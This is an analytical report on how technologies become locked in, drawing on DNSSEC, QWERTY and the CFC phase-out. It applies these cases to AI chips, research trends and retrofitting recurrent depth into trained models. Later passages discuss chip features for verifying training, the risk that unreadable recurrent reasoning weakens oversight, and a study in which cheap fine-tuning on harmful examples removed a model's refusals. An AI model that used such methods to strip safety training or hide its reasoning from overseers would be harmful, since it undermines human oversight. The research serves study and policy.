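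DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain name is signed and the user's server checks the signature. *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), by APNIC's chief scientist Geoff Huston, estimates that both conditions hold for about 1% of lookups. About a third of users were behind servers that checked signatures, and 3.2% of lookups were for signed names. The estimate multiplies the two rates (0.33 × 3.2%), which assumes they are unrelated.

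Huston blames the economics. The companies that run the domain name system would bear the cost of DNSSEC, while the benefit would go to users, who can't see whether anyone has checked a signature. He contrasts it with TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, whose first public version Netscape released in 1995. TLS needs only the browser, the website and a company that issues certificates to vouch for the site. By 2024 it protected over 97% of web requests. Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, accepted the economic argument but suspected that DNSSEC's design also discourages adoption. Domain owners have often had to copy keys by hand between several companies, and a mistake can make their website unreachable. Software can now copy the keys automatically, but .com domains, which make up 42% of the total, can't use it until ICANN, the body that oversees domain names,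 approves.

One episode in Huston's history closely resembles the worry that alignment theory will arrive too late. In 2012, engineers standardised DANE, which would let a website publish its own encryption key in the signed domain name system (DNSSEC) without needing a certificate company. Huston thinks DANE might have replaced those companies if somebody had proposed it in the mid-1990s. By 2021, browsers and websites relied on certificates so heavily that changing looked too expensive. The example is imperfect because most domains lack DNSSEC, so DANE might have failed anyway.

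The success of TLS suggests that people can sometimes make an insecure system much safer without replacing it, though the underlying weakness may remain. Huston's *Why is Securing BGP just so Damn Hard?* (The ISP Column, 2019) describes how an attacker could falsify a route, use it to trick a certificate authority into issuing a false certificate, and then read traffic that TLS appears to protect.

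### The QWERTY keyboard

The economist Paul David started the argument over the typewriter keyboard with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes developed the layout for an early machine whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession, and Remington began selling it in the 1870s. Later machines jammed less, but typists had begun to learn QWERTY by touch. Employers therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the layout.

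August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented a different keyboard layout in 1936 that put the most common letters where the fingers rest. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which disputes David's account, quotes his conclusion that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely" into its standard.

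A return that fast is suspicious, because any large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit. The machines weren't hard to get either. Time reported early on that most typewriter manufacturers offered the Dvorak keyboard, but that only 1,000 had been sold. The same report described a school run by the University of Chicago, where teachers said children learned twice as fast on Dvorak.

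Much of the evidence for the Dvorak layout came from people with a stake in the result. *Time* covered a typing contest in which Dvorak's own students beat other college students, and thought the win would help him "toward fortune". The fastest typist there was a high-school student. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), argued that the Navy had compared groups of typists that differed from the start, and pointed out that Dvorak was then serving in the Navy as an expert on such studies. They preferred a 1956 experiment that Earle Strong ran for the US government. Strong's ten typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that, typists who had stayed with QWERTY gained more from extra practice than those who had switched. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias too.

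Computer users can now change their keyboard layout in a few seconds in the settings, but almost nobody does. They would still have to relearn how to type, but if Dvorak were even 20% faster, people who type for a living would probably make the effort. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an early standard can last for 150 years, but not that this does much harm. It may be what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence, where an early choice persists but does little harm. An AI design could last in the same way without making alignment any harder.

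### The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been in use for more than forty years when scientists discovered that they were dangerous. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor poisonous, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, insulating foam and air conditioners. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

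The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had confirmed that CFCs caused this loss. They agreed at first to halve CFC consumption, then tightened the treaty twice. Industrialised countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

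American industry valued the equipment that depended on CFCs at well over $100 billion in the United States alone. But the treaty limited the production of new CFCs and did not restrict the use of existing machines. Because most owners could keep a refrigerator or air conditioner until it wore out, the change cost far less than that figure suggested.

It also helped that a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were best able to make the substitutes. DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs. A company that stopped alone would have lost sales to its rivals, but the treaty made them all stop together. In the condition for switching under competition, kqH > C + D, this removes most of D, the loss from falling behind. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer countries set up a fund to pay for conversion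 in poorer ones, which lowered C there.

The replacement was also fairly narrow. Someone whose refrigerator has a different fluid in it doesn't have to learn anything new. Some of the substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

For the claim about alignment theory, CFCs are the most important counterexample of the four. Molina and Rowland's result was theoretical and came decades after CFCs were adopted, yet governments still phased them out. However, industrialised countries took 22 years after the paper to end production, and a visible hole in the ozone layer did a lot to persuade people. Those who expect AI to fail suddenly don't expect a similar warning in time to respond.

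A recent change in internet routing was faster still, though it took much less work. Between April and July 2026, the share of China's routes with valid RPKI records rose from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik. China's national internet registry published most of the new records for a handful of big telecoms companies, and one signed record grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Nobody had to replace any equipment, and publishing records is the easy half of the job. But the protocol and the fix were the same as in countries where coverage had risen slowly for years, so the speed must have come mainly from how few organisations had to act.

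### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit the first half of this well, because in 1930 no one had any reason to think about the upper atmosphere. They fit the second half less well, because control was still possible sixty years later. The domain name system has the opposite pattern. A researcher reported the weakness in 1990, when the internet connected only about 300,000 computers, so ignorance wasn't the main obstacle for long. But engineers took seven years to publish the first standard for a solution, and by then the internet connected more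 than 16 million computers. Even after that, few organisations had a reason to pay for the solution.

People who want alignment theory early are trying to solve the first half of the dilemma by learning about a technology's dangers before it spreads. Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast well enough for this. He advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, even if another option looked better. In the deadline R + a < L, early theory brings forward R, the date of the theoretical result, while Collingridge's advice delays L, the lock-in date. A developer could do both, for example by funding theory and keeping a second architecture in working order.

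### Features that make replacement harder

The cases differ in how many people had to agree, whether their choices had to match, how long the equipment lasted and who suffered if nothing changed.

| Technology | Who had to change | Need to match others | Life of the investment | Who bears the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Dozens of utilities and governments | Moderate, through shared fuel suppliers and rules | 40 years or more | Partly the public | Still dominant |
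| Internet routing | About 78,000 networks | Very strong | Several years | Mostly other networks | Partly fixed after 17 years |
| Domain names | Millions of domain owners and many server operators | Strong | Several years | Mostly users | Fix still rare after 28 years |
| QWERTY | Millions of typists and their employers | Strong, between skills and machines | A working life | Typists and employers, if there is any | Still dominant |
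| CFCs | A few large producers, then their customers | Weak | 10 to 20 years | Everyone | Industrialised countries stopped production nine years after the treaty |

How long equipment lasts seems to affect how hard a technology is to replace less than one might expect. Routers last only a few years, so networks have replaced theirs several times since 2009 and could have started rejecting false route announcements each time. Equipment that used CFCs lasted longer, but its owners still switched to alternatives.

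The number of independent adopters looks more important, especially when each one's benefit depends on what the others do. Huston reached a similar view in The ISP Column from the history of internet technologies. The failed technologies he lists tend to need nearly everyone to take part, produce a shared benefit instead of an individual one, and offer nothing to early adopters. BGPSEC has all of these problems, while TLS has none of them because a single website and its visitors benefit from it immediately.

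People are unlikely to replace a technology voluntarily when the harm it causes falls on others. Governments could still regulate CFCs because there were only a few producers and an acceptable substitute existed. The networks that use internet routing and domain names cross national borders, and no comparable authority covers all of them.

By these standards, AI is a mixed case. A few companies train the most capable models, just as a few companies made CFCs, so a government could regulate them all fairly easily. Far more businesses build on those models, and they would resist a change more strongly the more of their own work it forced them to redo.

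Five cases can't show how common lock-in is, and most of these are famous because attempts to replace a technology failed. Historians seldom write about a standard that engineers dropped after three years. Selecting cases this way can also make a feature look predictive when it isn't. Suppose 80% of locked-in technologies have many independent adopters. That would mean little if 80% of easily replaced technologies did too, and finding out would require a sample chosen without regard to outcome. The typewriter would appear in such a sample twice, once for the machine, which offices gave up within about twenty years of the personal computer's arrival, and once for its keyboard, which they kept.

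## Statistics on AI research methods, chips and data centres

Offices kept the typewriter's keyboard after they gave up the typewriter, and AI developers may be keeping an early design choice in a similar way. Companies buy new chips every few years, but almost all of these chips are suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, and such multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation. How firmly this ties developers to neural networks depends on how far researchers have converged on them and how much equipment and software would have to change for developers to switch.

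### Diversity in AI research up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether the field was converging too early on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They gave light-water reactors as one example of what can go wrong when a field converges too early. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by August 2020. To find the AI papers, they started with just under 89,000 papers in four subject categories, then searched the other categories for papers that used the same technical terms unusually often. They used a statistical model to group words that tend to occur together into 750 topics, then removed 193 topics that were too generic or too hard to interpret.

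They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly the papers are spread across the topics. Weitzman diversity depends only on how different the topics are, so a topic with few papers counts as much as a popular one. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results.

The table applies simple versions of these measures to an invented field with two topics. Balance here is the chance that two random papers are about different topics. The distance between image research and video research is 0.2, and between image research and automated theorem proving it is 0.9.

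| Papers in the field | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% images, 50% video | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 50% images, 50% theorem proving | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 90% images, 10% theorem proving | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

If theorem proving shrank from half the field to a tenth, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity would fall sharply, but Weitzman diversity would stay the same.

In the real data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different topic model and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were similar, though in some versions diversity declined at the end.

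Diversity also rose during the years when deep learning took over. These trends are compatible because the topics include what people use AI for, so a field that applied the same kind of network to X-rays, traffic and pandemics would look diverse by all three measures. The topics that shrank as a share of the field are better evidence of convergence on one method. Symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, shrank, and statistical methods other than deep learning shrank slightly. Computer vision and language, where deep learning worked best, grew quickly.

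Companies contributed to about 10% of AI research, ten times their share in other subjects. In repeated random samples of 1,000 papers with company involvement and 1,000 without, the company papers were less diverse by every measure used. Companies wrote more about advertising, recommendation systems, reinforcement learning and faster graphics chips, while universities wrote more about medical images, law and ethics.

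The difference between companies and other organisations looks weaker when organisations are compared individually. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them over three years, allowing for how many papers each had published. By their reported t-values, companies differed clearly from other organisations in only five of the 18 versions of the analysis. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, alongside Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. A narrow focus may therefore have as much to do with working at the leading edge as with seeking profit. If so, the best-known universities can't be relied on to keep researching alternatives to deep learning.

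### Research since 2020

A later study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers the years in which chatbots became popular. The researchers compared random pairs of computer-science papers from each year between 2015 and 2025, drawn from a collection of about 440,000, and measured the distance between two papers by how little their technical terms overlapped. The average distance fell at an almost constant rate over the decade, slightly more slowly after 2021, while in physics and mathematics it hardly changed. The researchers attribute the fall to computer scientists gathering around areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

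However, the growth of AI within computer science could produce this result even if AI itself had not narrowed. If AI papers rise from 20% to 50% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 25%, so the average pair has more in common.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analyses 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Machine translation, once a central topic at the main language-processing conference, stopped growing.

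The conferences also became much larger. Excluding language-model papers, they had about 8,400 papers in 2022 and 16,080 in 2025, so the number of other papers nearly doubled. Some of those papers probably used language models without listing them as a keyword, but there is no sign in the figures that other research disappeared.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that many topics stay small for years and then surge within one to three years. Their method for predicting these surges from early publication patterns identified 63% of them, but only 27% of its predictions were correct, compared with 13.5% for topics picked at random. A theorist who waits for a new approach to become popular may have only a year or two before much of the field is using it.

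Its warnings for 2026 to 2028 include reasoning, AI agents and models that handle images as well as text, most of which extend language models instead of replacing them. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar change between 2020 and 2025, from improving model architecture to combining perception, reasoning and interaction. Many researchers seem to treat the basic design as settled enough to build on, which is how increasing returns begin.

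### The hardware lottery

Some designs may have lost only because they ran badly on the computers of their time. Hooker (2020) used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her best-known example. Researchers had worked out most of the basic ideas by the 1980s, including backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. But ordinary processors carry out a few instructions at a time, very quickly, while a neural network needs an enormous number of simple multiplications that could run in parallel. For decades, networks large enough to be useful took too long to train, and many researchers concluded that neural networks were a poor idea.

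Graphics chips removed this obstacle, because they already calculated millions of pixels at once. In 2012, a Google team used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers at Stanford trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

A design that needs less arithmetic can still take longer to train if it uses a chip's capacity poorly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new design needs half as much arithmetic as a transformer but uses only 10% of a chip's capacity because its calculations are irregular, while the transformer uses 40%. The new design will take twice as long to train. Special software that raised its use of the chip to 40% would let it train in half the transformer's time, but few people will pay for that software while the design looks slow.

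Something like this happened to capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images. Google engineers Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that existing chips and software ran them so inefficiently that researchers had trouble testing them at a useful size. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, as might the rejected reactors.

The word "lottery" fits the first stage better than the present one. Video games produced a chip suited to neural networks by luck, but chip companies now design for neural networks because their customers run them. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip-design specialists, an idea that doesn't fit these chips is at best a high-risk long shot. Hooker warned that specialised chips make it more and more expensive to depart from the usual methods. In Arthur's terms, every sale of such a chip pays for improvements that make the next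 neural network cheaper to run.

Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, extends the idea to the tools for producing software. AI coding agents work best for organisations that already have suitable tests, well-organised code and staff who know how to direct them, an effect she calls a software engineering lottery. As more organisations adopt one company's agents and adapt their procedures and skills to them, changing supplier becomes expensive. She calls this software production lock-in.

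Her argument is conceptual, and she does not measure the cost of switching. Coding agents could also weaken the lottery. Schieferdecker cites field experiments with 4,867 developers in which an AI assistant increased completed tasks by about 26% on average. If agents became good at writing fast code for unfamiliar designs, the special software in the invented example might take days to write instead of months, and more ideas would get a fair test.

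### New designs within the current paradigm

Developers have converged on neural networks but keep changing them. Since Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, at least three large changes have spread among leading models.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion at a time.

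Developers have also reduced the computation needed for attention, in which a transformer compares each piece of a text with all the earlier ones. A text of 100,000 pieces contains about five billion such pairs. Hybrid models keep some attention layers and replace the rest with layers that need less computation and carry forward a fixed-size summary. In Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in 2025, three out of every four layers use such a summary instead of attention.

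The third change is in training. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Developers can reward a model automatically when a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests. A more recent change is recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times.

These examples are evidence against the view that early choices have fixed the design of AI in detail, because developers adopted each of them within a few years. But all of them kept large neural networks and pretraining on text, and all ran on existing chips. Mamba's developers, for example, designed this alternative to attention, which needs less computation, around the way graphics chips move data in and out of memory. Ideas that can't be adapted to existing chips are much harder to get started.

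A change within a paradigm can matter as much for alignment as a new paradigm. Training models to reason in writing, for example, gave overseers far more to read. Theory about which kinds of reasoning to encourage could therefore have guided an important choice in 2024, long after the field had settled on neural networks.

### When the next paradigm might arrive

A new paradigm would reopen more of these choices. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how soon one might come. He dates the multi-layer neural network to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010, and the transformer and large language model to 2017, then applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

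One common version of the rule says that if n years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within t years is

t/(n + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so an advance of that size has a 50% chance of arriving within another nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. An advance as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than these estimates, because there are more AI researchers than ever and AI systems may soon help them.

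The estimate is rough because it depends on which events belong on the list and uses only the time since the last one. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer network, the same rule would have given an even chance of a comparable advance by 1987. Alexander dates the next one, deep learning, to 2010. The rule allowed a 23% chance of a wait at least that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it does show that the rule is consistent with a wide range of outcomes.

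Alexander also thinks that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried existing proposals, before progress resumed. If he is right, language models persist because developers want them, not because of lock-in. But his prediction of a quick switch assumes that the new paradigm could run on the chips that companies already own, and an idea that had lost the hardware lottery might need different ones.

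Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects no such delay. He thinks language models will never reach general intelligence. His example of such intelligence is the ability to found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. Humans can do this, so some learning algorithm must be able to. He points out that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure and that the human genome is too small to contain a very complicated design. He concludes that a simpler and far more efficient algorithm remains to be discovered, and guesses that it could train on a single gaming graphics card.

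Critics doubt both the simplicity and the hardware estimate. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing each as a single byte would take a few thousand times the memory of a gaming card, although a brain-like algorithm might not need to copy every connection. Critics also object that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does, which may mean that most of the gains come from scale. A defender of Byrnes can reply that these alternatives take the same general approach as the transformer and share its limits.

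If Byrnes is right, present investments will not lock in the design that matters most, and theorists still have a chance to influence it. But they may get very little warning, because a small group could discover the algorithm and soon build a dangerous system from it. The lock-in date L would then almost coincide with the arrival of transformative AI T. Theory about transformers would also lose much of its value. Theorists who take this possibility seriously have reason to study brain-like systems, or learning agents in general, before anyone can build them.

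### How quickly chips turn over

If future AI needs data centres, the age of their equipment limits how fast developers can change direction. If the total computing power of installed AI chips grows by a factor g each year, then t years ago it was g^−t of today's total. Chips older than t years can supply at most that share now, and less if their owners have switched some off.

| Yearly growth factor g | Older than 1 year | Older than 2 years | Older than 3 years | Older than 5 years |
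|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 2.3 | 43% | 19% | 8% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1% |

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. At that rate, chips more than two years old provide less than a fifth of the total, even if none have worn out.

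Company accounts suggest that the chips themselves last longer. In 2025 Amazon began spreading the cost of some servers over five years instead of six, because AI was making equipment outdated faster. Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years that same year. These periods are estimates of how long the equipment will be worth using, and owners can run it for longer.

Part of the growth in computing power comes from faster chips, so turnover is slower when measured by the number of chips. If g is 2.5 and each year's chips are 40% faster than the last, the number of chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and around 31% of them would be more than two years old. If growth in computing power slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the existing chips would still provide 44% of total computing power after two years.

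A decision to change chips also takes effect slowly, because designing a chip and getting it into production usually takes two to three years. Suppose developers agreed today on a different type of chip, deliveries began in three years, and everyone bought only the new type from then on. At a growth factor of 2.5, the new type would supply 84% of computing power two years after deliveries began. The adoption lag a would be about five years, most of it before the first delivery.

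### Commitments that last longer than chips

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts of power in 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. This is growth of 16% to 20% a year. At the upper rate, shown in the table's first row (g = 1.2), 69% of capacity is more than two years old. Power use for AI alone is probably growing faster than the total, since AI is projected to use about 70% of data-centre capacity by 2030.

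The money involved is large enough to create pressure of its own. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States. Schön and colleagues also cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and will pass $1 billion per model by 2027 if this continues.

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 graphics chips in 122 days. Supplying electricity usually takes longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had started operating nearly five years after requesting a grid connection. Electricity contracts can last much longer. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

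Such commitments tie a company to using a lot of computing power but barely to any one architecture, because a building with enough electricity and cooling can hold many kinds of chip. A twenty-year power contract would lock in an AI design only if the alternative needed far less computing power, as Byrnes expects, or a different kind of site.

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips, and have accumulated code and expertise that work best with it. They can replace every chip in a data centre within five years and still depend on CUDA as much as before if the new chips are also Nvidia's. Similarly, internet networks replaced their routers several times without fixing the routing protocol. The turnover calculation therefore counts the opportunities to switch but doesn't measure how likely developers are to take them.

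Debt doesn't depend on the design of the AI either, but it makes delay more expensive. A company that has borrowed to build data centres must make its repayments whether or not it pauses to redesign its models. In the condition for switching, kqH > C + D, the debt raises D, the developer's expected loss from falling behind. A lender might accept a pause if every competitor had to pause too, but is less likely to accept one that only its borrower chose.

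### Chip features for verifying how chips are used

Governments or companies that agreed to limit dangerous AI training would want to check that the others were complying. Chips could help with this, but some of the necessary features have to be included before the chips are made. Whether to include those features is therefore the clearest example in AI of a choice with a fixed deadline.

The basic feature is a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip can use the key to sign a message, so an inspector can confirm which chip sent it. Software alone can't provide this securely, because an owner could copy a key from one machine to another.

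A signed message can show roughly where a chip is. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the computer.

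Checking what a chip is computing is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the neural network they hold in memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would test whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched it. A developer who had secretly trained a larger model would have to explain fingerprints that matched none of the declared runs.

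Features like these could make the binding promises in Armstrong and colleagues' race more practical, since each team could see whether the others were taking the agreed precautions. Designers could add them before there is a complete theory of alignment, because a key and a secure way of recording activity are useful for many possible rules. Inspectors could then update the software as theorists learned more about which kinds of training are dangerous.

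The option would remain open even if one generation of chips lacked the right features. Some chips already contain suitable keys because customers want proof that their data is safe on a rented machine, and a software update might be enough to adapt these chips. Inspectors could also monitor the cables between chips or count the machines in a building. If all new chips had the right features from a certain date, chips without them would supply at most 16% of computing power two years later, assuming that total computing power grows 2.5-fold each year.

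That falling percentage can be misleading, though, because the old chips remain. Unless they break or their owners scrap them, together they could still do any computation that all the world's chips could do on the day the rule began. If that is already enough to train a dangerous model, the risk depends on how much of the old stock a developer could hide, and each year the rule is delayed adds to that stock.

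## Experiments on changing AI models late in development

A company that replaces its chips may still have a model whose design it wants to change. Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the company has good reason to try altering the one it has. Researchers have altered finished models and measured how much extra training each change takes and how much performance is lost. Their results give a rough idea of C, the direct cost of switching, for a model's architecture and behaviour, and show how changing the architecture can affect oversight.

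### Adding recurrent depth to a finished model

A model with recurrent depth passes each token (a word or part of a word) through some of its layers several times, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything.

In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three existing models of about a billion parameters each into recurrent models. In one of them, TinyLlama, they removed six of the 22 layers. Text then passed once through the first four remaining layers, several times through the next eight, and once through the last four. To repair the damage from removing layers, they trained the model on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a stage they called healing. They then trained it on another 26 billion tokens that included mathematics and high-quality answers.

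For comparison, they gave the unconverted TinyLlama the same training. When the converted model ran its repeated layers 32 times, it solved 51% of a set of school maths problems, against 45% for the unconverted model. It also scored slightly higher on all seven tests of general knowledge and common sense. Healing raised the converted model's score on easy science questions from 53% to 65%, and the unconverted model's from 61% to 63%.

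TinyLlama's original training used 3 trillion tokens, and the conversion used 1.7% as many. For most of the conversion, each token passed through about 40 layers instead of 22, so total compute was roughly 3% of the original.

In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-1.7B, a model from Alibaba, kept all its layers and ran the whole stack up to three times. Initially, the later passes made worse predictions than the first. Two small changes fixed this. One was a learned number that controls how much of the original text the model mixes back in before each pass. The other ensured that every pass kept receiving some training. The conversion took 60 billion tokens and 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

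The converted model scored 71% on school maths, compared with 67% for the original after further training on the same text, and did better on nine of eleven tests. But an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, which needs about 28% more computation per token, beat it on all eleven. Marchenko and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

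In *UpLoop*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each middle layer repeatedly before passing the result to the next layer. They reasoned that early layers are not trained on the output of late ones, so sending that output back to the start would work poorly. Learned gates limit how much each repetition can change the result. With three passes, the average score on 20 tests rose from 51.9 to 58.1.

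| Study | Model converted | Extra training | Share of original compute | Result, compared with the unconverted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 52 billion tokens | About 3% | 51% instead of 45% on school maths |
| Marchenko and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 60 billion tokens | 0.5% | 71% instead of 67% on school maths |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 13 billion tokens | About 0.1% | 58.1 instead of 51.9 on average over 20 tests |

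The compute shares for TinyLlama and the larger Qwen3 are estimates based on the number of tokens and the number of layers each token passes through.

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, froze all the original weights of a half-billion-parameter model and trained only 6 million new ones. In the artificial task he used, the model reads rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve", and has to work out who comes last after a given number of passes. The model learned to take one step each time it repeated its layers.

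Converted models got about 84% of these problems right, while a model of the same size that wrote out its steps got 72%. On problems with more than ten steps, the converted models got 53% right and the other model got 2.5%. The converted model also answered 7.6 times faster. Results on such a narrow task are weak evidence about general reasoning, but they show why a developer might prefer reasoning that nobody can read.

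Changing the converted model again was much harder. Shapiro tried to teach it to follow the rules backwards, which a model could learn well on its own (63 of 64 problems). Every attempt to add this skill to the converted model failed, or damaged the model's earlier skill or general ability.

Researchers have also replaced the attention layers of finished models. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, did this to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, using an approximation of attention that takes less compute. They recovered about 78% of the performance that a simpler conversion lost on a test of general knowledge. Most conversion experiments have used smaller models. The work suggests that removing a component reduces performance more than reusing existing layers does.

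### Conversion in both directions

If a model cost $1 billion to train, adding recurrent depth would cost between $1 million and $30 million, based on the shares in the table. A leading developer could easily afford that. This is evidence against the idea that developers can't change a trained model's architecture without starting again.

The full cost would be higher. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), which converted a model with half a billion parameters, each training step took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as for the ordinary version. Converted models also take more computation to run. Marchenko and colleagues' model needs about 1.8 times as much per token as the original, and TinyLlama with 32 repetitions needs about twelve times as much. Each repetition also has to store its own intermediate results in memory, according to *Retrofitting Recurrent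 Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026), which applies a similar method to models that handle images.

Reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily, may cause further trouble. Marchenko and colleagues let one of their looped models learn when to stop repeating its layers. During reinforcement learning, it began stopping too early, until they changed how they trained the stopping mechanism. A company would have to solve such problems and then repeat its safety tests before selling the converted model.

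Some of the reported gains may also come from extra computation during training. Marchenko and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen3 on the same text, but the converted version used three times as much compute. They did not test whether the original would have caught up if trained on three times as much text. McLeish and colleagues did compare models at equal training compute, and the recurrent ones still did better at maths.

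Cheap conversion helps alignment theory if the theory recommends a design that developers can reach through it. It can also be a drawback if developers already have the safer design, because it makes that design easier to abandon. Suppose a company's overseers rely on its model writing out its reasoning, and a rival adds recurrent depth to its own model and gets better results with less written reasoning. The company could make the same change within weeks for a small fraction of what it spent on pretraining, so it would have little financial reason to keep the readable model.

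An agreement to keep reasoning readable would also be hard to check. If the 0.5% figure holds for larger models, inspectors would be looking for a secret training run perhaps two hundred times smaller than the original. They might do better to examine the finished models.

Going back is easy if the developer has saved a copy of the model from before the conversion. In Shapiro's version, switching off the added parts is enough. The developer loses the improved performance and any later training that depended on it. That loss could be large enough to cause lock-in, particularly if customers had come to expect the better model.

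So far, though, the advantage of recurrent depth looks modest. When Marchenko and colleagues trained models from scratch, an ordinary model that needed the same compute to run did as well or better on nearly every test. The recurrent-depth model also took 1.4 times as much compute to train. Its main benefit was having only 37% as many parameters to store, and developers would give up this saving more readily than a large gain in ability.

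### Adding good behaviour before or after pretraining

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour after pretraining, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. If this later training is enough to produce good behaviour, theorists can improve the training at almost any time. Otherwise, good behaviour has to begin in pretraining, and a developer who learns this too late must train a new model.

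Later training can be easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then answered many dangerous requests that it used to refuse.

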